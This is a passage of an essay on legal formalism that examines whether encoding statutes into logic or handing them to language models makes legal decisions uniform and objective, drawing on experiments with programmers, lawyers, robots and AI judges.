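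Someone also has to decide what the exceptions are. Alchourrón proposes that a circumstance is an implicit exception if the legislators would have excluded it had they considered it. He applies this test to *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*. The statute in that case made it illegal to help foreigners immigrate under a contract to perform labour or service of any kind. The Supreme Court held that it did not apply to a church that had hired a British pastor.

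Alchourrón argues that if the legislators would have exempted pastors, the Court applied the norm they had enacted. If they would have refused, it replaced their norm with an incompatible one. If they had no disposition either way, it made the norm more precise by adding to it. Asking what the legislators would have done gives exceptions a factual basis in principle, which a defender of objectivity should welcome. But Alchourrón concedes that claims about what legislators would have done often conceal the interpreter's political preferences, and a legislature with hundreds of members may have had no common disposition.

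More expressive logics are also harder to use in practice. According to a contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), simple systems are easier to understand and implement but prone to paradoxes, while those that can handle contrary-to-duty norms are less intuitive. Wiles gives the example of a rule that people who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room. Its full encoding needs separate symbols for being blond, the tie, wearing it, leaving and the time. Wiles remarks that no lawyer will ever write such a formula. Few lawyers will be able to check one either, which weakens the formalist's claim that encoding makes legal reasoning open to inspection.

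### Which kinds of completeness are attainable

Legislators can make a code normatively complete, for any fixed list of properties, by enacting a closure norm. They can also remove every conflict by ranking the norms and adopting a method for applying the ranking. A computer can then confirm that each generic case has exactly one answer under one reading of the text and one logic. This gives formalists much of the uniformity they want. The weakness is that a closure norm also settles cases nobody has thought about, because writing one sentence that covers a million combinations of properties takes far less time than considering them.

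Redondo argues that there are only two non-trivial ways to achieve unrestricted completeness. One is the formalist's closure norm. The other is to treat critical morality as a test of what the law is, so that a judge who finds no enacted answer looks for the morally correct one. The second could produce better answers, but it makes the law complete only if morality has an answer to every question, and a machine can use those answers only if someone can encode them. It therefore depends on the rationalist project that Kant's and Gewirth's interpreters have not yet completed.

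Gaps of knowledge need not prevent a decision, because a rule about the burden of proof can always settle who loses when the facts are missing, though the decision may be wrong about what happened. Gaps of recognition are harder to close. A legislature can define "couple" and add that anyone whose status is doubtful counts as single. But words have open texture, so new doubtful cases will arise under the definition, and Clark and Davies may also disagree about whether Anna's status is doubtful.

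No formal check can show that a code is free of axiological gaps, because a program cannot determine which properties ought to matter. If someone supplies a list of those properties, the program can find every case in which the code ignores one of them. Such a check would have helped the drafters of the German criminal code only if someone had already put danger to the mother's life on the list.

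## Whether one text yields one program

A computer that checks a code for gaps and conflicts works on one encoding of it. If encoding removes discretion, two teams that translate the same statute independently should produce programs that give the same answers. Formalists need this uniformity as much as they need uniformity among officials, because without it the discretion that Clark and Davies lose passes to the programmers.

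Researchers have tested this by giving one text to several encoders, some of them programmers, some lawyers and some language models.

### Fifty-two programs for one commute

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti experimented with the speed limit, a rule that appears to need no interpretation. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) covered the paper. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute. Then 52 programmers, working independently, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

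According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks for the task and also received a file of the speed limits along the route. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". They gave other students a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and also explained it aloud to one group.

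Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The students worked from the same recorded speeds and speed limits, so they must have disagreed about something else. An invented example shows what it was. Nadia drives through a 30 mph zone, and a sensor records her speed every second.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
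| Speed (mph) | 29 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 33 | 29 |

Three programmers could reasonably count her offences in three ways:

- Every reading above 30 is an offence. Nadia gets 8 tickets, for seconds 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 11.
- Every unbroken stretch above 30 is an offence. She gets 3, for seconds 2–4, second 6 and seconds 8–11.
- Every unbroken stretch above 35 is an offence, because police officers usually allow at least 5 mph. She gets 1, for seconds 9–10. With an allowance of 10 mph, she gets none.

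The totals also depend on how often the sensor takes a reading. If it took one only every other second, starting with the first, the same drive would produce 3, 2 and 1 tickets. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading, so whoever drafted the speed limit never had to decide how many offences there are in twelve seconds of driving.

Each of these programs would treat Nadia as it treats any other driver. Shay and colleagues made a similar point about their students' programs, that the code runs without bias but reflects the bias of whoever wrote it. In the terms used for Anna's case, the programs were each impartial but not uniform with one another.

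Some of the students who followed the letter of the law noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The car had also exceeded the limit on hills with its cruise control set exactly at the limit, which is a reason to allow drivers some margin. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), by the same four researchers, argues that legislators write many laws on the unstated assumption that enforcement will be lenient. If so, a programmer who encodes only the words leaves out part of what the legislators intended.

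However, the students had no legal training, and a traffic court would probably reject a separate ticket for each second of speeding. The extreme totals may therefore be due more to the students' inexperience than to the law.

### Lawyers encoding a copyright act

People with legal training might agree more closely. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Encoding legislation* by asking three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act 1968. The coders used a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. They first defined terms, each standing for a simple statement such as "the work is a computer program", then joined these into if-then rules.

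In the first week, each coder independently encoded four sections about fair dealing, which allow people to use protected works for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. In the second week, the coders met for two hours to agree on a list of key terms, then independently encoded three other sections on what copyright is and what infringes it.

Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two encodings by dividing the number of items they share by the average number of items in each. If one encoding has 60 items, another has 40, and they share 10, the similarity is 10/50, or 20%. They calculated this for the encodings as submitted and again after cleaning them, which mostly meant removing differences in capitals, verb tense and small words such as "the".

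*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a follow-up with eight law students in Dhaka. The researchers trained the students in a method that builds each term from the subject, predicate and object of a sentence, then split them into two groups of four. Each group produced one encoding of nearly the same sections. The researchers monitored the encoding of the sections on the nature and infringement of copyright, but left the groups to encode the fair-dealing sections and one other section on their own. The researchers then matched terms and rules that differed in wording but had the same meaning.

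The results of both experiments, as average similarity, were:

| | Terms, as written | Terms, after cleaning or matching | Rules, as written | Rules, after cleaning or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups, unmonitored | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Two groups, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

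These figures probably understate how much the coders agreed. If one coder writes "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another writes it as two, their programs behave identically. The coders also divided the text differently. For the "research or study" exception, one used a single term and another used eight, which separated research from study and lecturing from teaching. Witt and colleagues later wrote a rule connecting the eight terms to the single one.

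But some differences that look like matters of style could change a result. Section 31(1)(c) gives copyright owners an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals of a literary, musical or dramatic work, "other than a computer program". One coder wrote a single rule:

- If the work is protected and is *not* a computer program, the owner has the right.

Another wrote a rule with an exception that defeats it:

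- If the work is protected, the owner has the right.
- If the work is a computer program, the owner does not have the right.

Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound. Yet in the logic they describe, a rule applies only when someone has established all its conditions. If the file does not record whether the work is a computer program, the single rule does not give the owner the right, because it requires someone to establish that the work is not a program. The rule with an exception gives the owner the right unless someone establishes that the work is a program. The two coders have therefore placed the burden of proof on different people, although the phrase they were translating from the Act does not specify who bears it. The clause about abandoned infants in the British Nationality Act caused a similar difficulty.

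The coders also disagreed about whether section 40(2) creates an obligation. It lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two coders wrote this as an obligation to consider those matters, and the third did not. Witt and colleagues think "shall" creates an obligation here. They also doubt that research and study should share a single term, since an Australian court had considered the two separately.

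Agreeing on terms made the coders' terms more similar almost by definition, because they then used the agreed list. It increased the similarity of their rules much less. Even after cleaning, pairs of coders shared well under half of their rules on average. The comparison between the weeks is also rough, because the coders encoded different sections each week.

The monitored groups did far better, and the follow-up presents this as a drastic improvement. However, the monitors came from the team that had devised the method. If they guided both groups towards the encoding they expected, the groups' agreement partly reflected the monitors' views. The unmonitored result is more informative, with a rule similarity of 38%, compared with 17% for the three coders who had worked alone on nearly the same sections. So the method may help, but the two studies matched rules differently and included only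 three coders and two groups. Some of the students also misread the provisions, and none was a native speaker of English.

Neither study tested how often the finished programs reach different results, which is what a benefits office or a copyright owner would most want to know. The speeding experiment did, because the researchers ran every program on the same commute. Running the copyright encodings on the same few hundred disputes would show which differences in wording are harmless and which change who wins.

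### Language models as translators

Encoding by hand is slow. Experienced coders are said to manage four or five pages a day, and many burn out. A language model that did the translation would save most of that work, and if everyone used the same model, it might also remove the differences between coders.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, tested eight models on 22 short passages from an Australian code that protects telephone and internet customers. The passages covered how companies must handle complaints. The models received step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, and the researchers judged the rules they produced on six criteria. The first was whether the rules covered everything in the passage. The other five were whether each rule's syntax, meaning, deontic label (obligation, permission or prohibition), conditions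 and choice of terms were right. A rule that failed one of these five counted as failing all the later ones.

The score for a passage is the average share of the five questions that each rule passes, halved if the rules omit part of the passage. Suppose a model writes two rules. One passes all five questions. The other has the right syntax and meaning but labels a permission as an obligation, so it passes only two. The average of 1 and 0.4 is 0.7, which falls to 0.35 if the model also missed part of the passage.

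Horner and colleagues also compared the models' work with an encoding by experts, which had 52 rules. They counted a model's rule as a full match when it had the same conditions and conclusion as an expert's rule.

| Model | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the model's rules that matched | Share of the experts' rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
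| GPT-4o, trained further on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

In this comparison the models gave every term the correct deontic label, but they named terms inconsistently. The experts used one term for whether a company can resolve a complaint within 15 days, while models repeatedly invented new names for it across passages. A program treats "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days" as unrelated unless someone connects them, so a fact entered under one name has no effect on a rule that uses the other.

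References between clauses caused a similar failure. One passage allows a company to close a complaint if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a term for having complied with those clauses, but did not use it when they encoded the clauses. The program could therefore never conclude that the company had complied, so it could never allow a complaint to be closed on that ground.

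A model could differ from the experts because their encoding was incomplete. One clause requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who are dissatisfied with its timetable or who ask it to treat their complaint as urgent. The experts' encoding left out the customers who ask for urgent treatment, and some models lost marks for including them. The comparison therefore measures agreement with a particular group of experts, as Horner and colleagues acknowledge. In their view, every encoding is an interpretation, and only a court can give an authentic one, and only for provisions disputed before it.

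Using one model for everything would not guarantee uniformity either. The researchers chose settings meant to make the models' output repeatable, yet the same model still gave different encodings of the same text. An agency can avoid this by translating a statute once and keeping the result, but that result is only one of several the model might have produced. Models have improved a great deal since this study and would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a better model has to choose when the text supports two readings.

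### From sensors to facts, and from verdicts to movements

Using a program to control a machine requires two more translations. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) studies both with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The main rule forbids the cube from entering the centre cell unless a green sign permits it. Before each push, the robot predicts where the cube will end up and rejects the push if it would break the law.

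The *grounding isomorphism gap* is a mismatch between the world and the facts that the legal program receives. The robot estimates the cube's position from camera images, with an average error of 3.1 cm. A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has about 2 cm of space on each side, so an average error can put part of the estimated cube over the line. In one case out of a hundred, the error was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell.

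The robot kept the cube out of the forbidden cell in 64.7% of 400 runs, nearly six times as often as a robot that ignored the law. When the researchers gave it the cube's true position, it succeeded in 93% of runs with the same laws and planner, so most of the failures came from wrong facts, not from the legal reasoning. Wrong facts also led the program to derive duties that didn't apply. Another rule requires the robot to move the cube out of the centre cell. The program derived this duty 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else.

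Compliance rose to 88.7% when the robot left a margin for error by treating the cube as if it extended 4 cm further. Police officers who ignore the first 5 mph above the speed limit also allow for error, but their margin makes enforcement more lenient than the rule, whereas the robot's makes it stricter.

The *ontological isomorphism gap* is a mismatch between a legal conclusion and the physical limits meant to implement it. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the cube's centre or to any part of the cube. It could apply along the cube's whole path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored their existing runs against the rule under each reading.

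| Share of runs that complied | Where the cube rests | Along the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the cube | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube | 83.3% | 65.5% |

The robot made the same movements in every case, but its record ranges from nearly perfect to breaking the rule in a third of runs, depending on a choice an engineer would normally make without telling anyone.

Better cameras and better predictions can narrow the grounding gap, because the cube was in a definite place. They cannot help with the ontological gap, because even with the cube's position known to the millimetre, the rule would not specify which part of the cube counts. Waldner and colleagues recommend that lawmakers issue each rule with the physical definition they had in mind when they drafted it. They add that a legislator would hardly think of the alternative definitions, which became apparent only when they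 built the system. The recommendation is therefore hard to follow unless engineers help with the drafting.

### Principles written for language models

Developers also guide language models with principles in ordinary English, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. A model reads these principles directly, without a translation into logic, and judges whether an answer complies, so any disagreement comes from how the principles are interpreted.

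*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) compares model training with how legal systems deal with ambiguity. Courts give public reasons, higher courts review them, and legislatures and agencies can revise a rule that has caused trouble. Model training has nothing comparable, so different readings of one principle can make the model's behaviour inconsistent.

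Suppose the principle is "Do not give medical advice", and a user asks whether it is safe to drink wine while taking ibuprofen. Five readers judge whether a factual answer would break the principle. Three say yes and two say no. One simple measure of their disagreement is the share of pairs of readers who gave different answers, here 6 out of 10. If one of the two who said no changed sides, it would be 4 out of 10.

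He and co-authors propose two ways to reduce such disagreement. One is to revise the principle until readers agree more, as an agency might amend an unclear regulation. In the example, the new version could forbid recommending a treatment to a particular person but allow general facts about medicines. The other is to leave the principle alone and tell the model how to interpret it, as legal canons of interpretation guide judges. For example, an instruction to read prohibitions no more widely than their purpose requires could apply to every principle at once.

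Either method could make readings more consistent without bringing them closer to what the principle's authors wanted. A canon favouring narrow readings and one favouring broad readings would each produce agreement, but the model would answer the question about ibuprofen under one and refuse under the other.

### Letting an authority settle it

Encoders can reply that none of this counts against encoding. The speed limit never specified how to count offences, and officers had been filling the gap for decades without anyone noticing. Encoding revealed the gap, and an authority can now fill it for everyone. Shay and colleagues themselves recommend that a legislature or enforcement agency write a specification and test the software thoroughly. This would work well for a rule like the speed limit. A legislature could enact in one sentence that each unbroken stretch above the limit is a single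 offence, which would end most of the disagreement about Nadia.

If this reply is right, however, the original text did not determine the program. The programs agree because the authority made a new decision, and encoding the text only showed that one was needed. Revealing that need is useful, but it is less than formalists promised.

It also matters whether the authority ever clarifies an unclear text. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that the machine cannot reason about law by itself, so the programmer has to ensure that the program captures the statute's letter and intent. If the statute is unclear and no official clarifies it, the programmer's guess becomes the rule in practice. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) finds this problem in European rules for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' driving time. Where those rules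 are unclear, programmers end up deciding what counts as legal driving.

Such guesses can be expensive. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people the state had supposedly overpaid in benefits. As Witt and colleagues recount, the system contained legal errors, and the government claimed hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. The settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion.

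In some countries, coders cannot get an authoritative interpretation of a statute before they encode it. Australian courts decide what a statute means only when a case requires it, and the constitution does not let them advise coders beforehand. An agency can issue its own specification, but a court may later reject it. Applying some terms also depends on facts that nobody can know in advance, such as whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged the work it used. Witt and colleagues had their coders mark such terms with an asterisk to show users that a person has to decide.

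A specification also needs interpretation, because it is a text too. The copyright coders agreed on a list of terms, a kind of specification, and still wrote different rules.

Finally, encoding exposes an ambiguity only if someone notices it, and a single team can easily choose one reading without realising there was another. Shay and colleagues found the problem because they had 52 programs to compare. A single official encoding, such as supporters of Law as Code propose, would remove the disagreements between programs that reveal where a statute is unclear. A state could keep them by paying two teams to encode the statute separately, running both programs on several thousand past claims, and sending every claim on which they differ to the legislature or the responsible ministry before either program goes into use. Anna's claim might well have been sent for review in this way because of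 the couple rule.

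## Whether applying rules uniformly is judging objectively

Once an authority has settled what the disputed words in a statute mean, every office in a country can run the same program and get the same results. Formalists would call those results objective. Realists reply that a good judge also weighs consequences, fairness and sympathy, so applying the rule is only part of judging. Researchers can use language models to study this disagreement, because a model can decide a case from the same file that human judges read.

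### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann of Harvard and Lars Klöhn of Humboldt University in Berlin asked US federal judges to decide a real appeal from the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They made four versions of the file by portraying the defendant as either sympathetic or unsympathetic and having the lower court's decision either agree or conflict with precedent. If the judges cared only about law, they would uphold the decision more often when it agreed with precedent, and the defendant's portrayal would make no difference.

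According to MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), weak precedent had no detectable effect, while the defendant's characteristics had a large one.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 judges had also decided, and compared the decisions. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did.

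Posner and Saran, both at the University of Chicago, then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and also explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The portrait was legally irrelevant, and it influenced the judges but not the model, which is evidence of the model's impartiality. The evidence about precedent is less clear. The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight in each group, and a judge who gives little weight to a weak precedent is not necessarily ignoring the law.

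### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), concerned a more ordinary dispute. It repeated Klerman and Spamann's study *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide an invented car accident case. The accident happened in one state, both parties lived in another, and the court sat in a third. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, and their choice could determine whether the plaintiff's damages were capped.

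The researchers varied three things, as Klerman and Spamann explain: where the court sat, which of Kansas and Nebraska was the place of the accident and which the parties' home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. A court in Wyoming follows a rule, *lex loci delicti*, which selects the law of the place where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A rule fixes the answer in advance, whereas a standard names what matters and leaves the court to work out the answer. Klerman and Spamann took the South Dakota standard to require the law of the parties' shared home state. The legally correct answers were therefore:

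| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5 and several other models. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decider chose the correct law:

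| Decider | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' score could come from a completely consistent habit, although *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study, likens it to tossing a coin. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in both Wyoming rows and wrong in both South Dakota rows. A judge who always chose the state without a cap would be right in one row for each court.

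There are signs of both habits. In a 2023 summary, Spamann and Klerman say that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to follow the accident rule instead, and that the judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. The two models that scored 50% may likewise have been applying one doctrine to every case.

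Sympathy affected neither the judges nor GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't repeat the earlier finding that the model was less easily swayed by a party's character. It does suggest that GPT-5 avoided the judges' lean towards plaintiffs. The experiment mainly supports the claim that GPT-5 applies rules uniformly, since it gave the same answer whenever the legally relevant facts were the same.

The original study may have been in GPT-5's training data, because a draft was public by 2021. That alone would not explain its score, since GPT-4.1 also came out years after the draft and got only half the cases right. The scores of models with broadly similar architectures differed by 50 percentage points, which also counts against the claim that GPT-4o's formalism is deeply embedded in its architecture. That claim comes from Posner and Saran's post about the first experiment. The model Claude drafted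 the post, and they lightly edited it.

### Whether the judges made mistakes

Calling GPT-5 more objective than the judges assumes that the judges' departures from the law were mistakes. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as a departure from the law, but add that such departures may not always be lawless. Where the doctrine is a standard, a judge may be using the discretion it gives.

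That is plausible for South Dakota. The "most significant relationship" test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* (1971), an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement, the law of the place of injury governs personal injury claims unless another state has a closer connection. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident may have misjudged which state had the closer connection, but was at least considering the right question.

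Judges in the Wyoming version had no such latitude. They followed the law somewhat more often than those given the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Spamann and Klerman found the judges' decisions less predictable than expected even though the rule seemed clear. A Wyoming judge who awarded full compensation where the rule led to a cap had either misread the rule or set it aside. A realist might still defend the award, because it seems arbitrary that an injured person's compensation depends on which side of a state line the cars collided. But this is an objection to the rule itself. Under Aristotle's account of equity, a judge could depart from the rule only if the legislator would have made the same exception, and nothing suggests that Wyoming's lawmakers would have.

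Judges who were avoiding harsh results should have departed from the law mainly where it imposed the cap, while careless judges should have departed from it about equally often in every version. The bias towards plaintiffs fits the first pattern. The preference for the accident rule in South Dakota looks more like an old habit, since that rule sometimes leads to the cap. Probably some judges used discretion and others got the law wrong.

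Posner sees the judges' apparent weakness as a strength. In a 2025 dialogue, Norton and Rapoport quote the first paper's argument that judges can depart from rules when following them would produce morally or socially bad outcomes. The paper adds that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than they are. Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

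This argument assumes that where the judges differed from the students, experience had made the judges better. Judges learn from experience when a rule will do harm, but they may also become more confident in their sympathies, and nobody marks their work as a professor marks a student's. Experienced judges also disagree about whether departing from the law is part of their job. Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says that if the law and evidence compelled a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". Norton might then add a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. A judge who does this still decides the case as a formalist, while criticising the rule separately.

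According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace judges for three main reasons. First, the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its decision. Second, human judges work within a complex structure of courts and political pressures that would be hard to copy. Third, models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which justify decisions by rules and leave out much of what influenced the judge.

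The last reason would help explain why models are formalists, since few judges admit in their opinions that they felt sorry for somebody. It does not show that formalism is wrong. If judges present their decisions as applications of rules because the public is entitled to such decisions, a machine that decides by applying rules is doing what judges say they do. In close cases, though, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His objection is about accountability, so greater accuracy would not answer it.

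### Who writes the instruction

Other experiments suggest that a model's formalism depends heavily on its instructions. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments used short invented cases and covered about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.

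Asking for reasons or supplying precedents barely changed the models' answers. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them a little less rigid. Katz and Zamir therefore had slightly more success with such prompts than Posner and Saran did. The models also varied much less than people from one decision to the next.

If the benefits office tells a model to apply the couple rule, the model may refuse every claimant in Anna's position. If the office tells it to be fair, it may pay them all. Either policy would be uniform, but a single sentence in the instructions, which Anna will probably never see, would have decided thousands of claims. The low variation is evidence that the model is uniform under a fixed instruction, but it gives no reason to prefer one instruction to the other.

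Newer models appear better at combining law with circumstances, at least in criminal cases. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on 128 of them. Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case: the one the court had reached, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that relied on grounds the law did not support. The models received the evidence, the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, but not the outcome. Tu and colleagues then identified which judgment each model's decision was closest to, based on the type of outcome and the length of the sentence.

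| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

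The four commercial models erred towards rigidity in 39 of the 53 cases they missed. The three models with openly published weights more often erred towards unsupported grounds. GPT-5.6 missed only eight cases, too few to show much about the direction of its errors.

These results don't contradict Posner and Saran's. Criminal law often tells judges to consider culpability and harm in sentencing, so a model that weighs these is still following the law. The studies also measure different things. Klerman and Spamann scored judges by whether they followed the law, while Tu and colleagues score models by whether they agree with judges. A model that copied the courts' mistakes would do well on the second measure, so agreement with courts is a kind of uniformity between machines and people, and it supports objectivity of content only as far as the courts were right.

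### Exceptions to exceptions

The choice-of-law case only required identifying the court's doctrine and then looking up a place. Many statutes, however, contain exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on such rules, though not every model did every task. They wrote 225 scenarios: 99 on two real requirements for British citizenship (knowledge of life in the UK and of English), 68 on an invented law for certifying spacecraft crews, and 58 on an invented insurance policy for construction work.

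Part of the spacecraft law runs:

- A crew member must have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age and mission.

Let A stand for having the hours and the licence, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission and D for having 1,000 hours. A person satisfies this part of the law if and only if

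A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D.

All the applicants in the next table satisfy the formula and are eligible. The numbers show how many times out of three each model answered "eligible" in March 2026.

| Applicant | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital mission | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
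| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Simpson and colleagues think the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. The applicant in the last row needs no exemption, since a licence and 999 hours meet the ordinary requirement. Opus still answered "ineligible" every time, perhaps because the mission had cancelled the exemption for age.

Opus got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, or about 90%. When the researchers ran the seven failures ten more times each, it was wrong in all 70 trials. They then prompted the model to check every exemption separately. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, so its accuracy dropped to 65%.

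The models did much better on simpler rules. Every model tested on the life-in-the-UK requirement scored 100%. The leading models also scored 100% on the English requirement, but the small GPT-5-nano scored only 49%. GPT-5.4 got every spacecraft scenario right but missed 3.4% of the insurance scenarios, where exceptions were nested five deep.

This study and Posner and Saran's can both be right, because a formalist can still be wrong about what a rule implies. Opus had no sympathy or dislike for the 59-year-old pilot and gave the same answer on every run, but its refusals were legally wrong.

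The models were less consistent from one month to the next. In April 2026, the researchers repeated some of the tests under the same model names. Opus's error rate on the spacecraft law had fallen to 1.5%, and GPT-5.4 now got every insurance scenario right with an unchanged prompt. The models had become more accurate without any announcement of a new version, but this meant that two pilots with identical records could have received opposite decisions a month apart under the same law.

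Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells an alternative in which a language model drafts formal rules from the legal text, people test them, and a logical solver applies them. The solver scored 225 out of 225, but the researchers measured it against the rules they had given it, so a perfect score was expected. They say their guarantee covers only the execution of the rules, not the drafting. A comparison on 949 cases from nine existing legal tests is more persuasive. Their system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. None of the models in the study is now among the strongest, so today's strongest models probably fail less often on these tasks.

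A model can also apply the same rule differently when it is given other rules alongside it, even without a formal exception. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models that check whether conduct violates written rules, including rules from OpenAI's specification for its own models. The models were given each rule first alone and then as part of the full set. Verdicts on the same scenarios changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and were generally more lenient with the full set.

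Many of the largest changes concerned style, such as warmth. But the models also became more lenient in applying a rule about trying to prevent imminent harm. Some of this may be reasonable, since lawyers also read each section of a statute in light of the others. It is a problem, though, if surrounding rules that are irrelevant to the case still change the result.

### Asking a model what words mean

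Kieffaber stipulates that the imaginary Judge.AI interprets every word perfectly. Some real judges have begun asking language models what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the parties disputed whether James Snell's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit joined the court's opinion, which decided the appeal on another ground, but wrote separately to describe asking ChatGPT and other models the question. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"* reproduces his introduction, in which he calls the idea a modest proposal.

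Newsom, a textualist, argued that models can help judges find a text's ordinary meaning because they learn from everyday language in advertisements, news stories and online conversations, and respond to context. He wanted judges to use them as one tool among several, and thought they were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries.

*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a 2022 case in which a Florida judge struck down a federal requirement to wear masks on public transport. The statute allowed measures for "sanitation", whose dictionary senses include active cleaning and keeping things clean. The judge thought only the second sense covered masks. After searching a large collection of texts, the judge found that the word more often meant active cleaning and ruled against the government. Scholars who did their own analyses of ordinary meaning reached the opposite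 conclusion.

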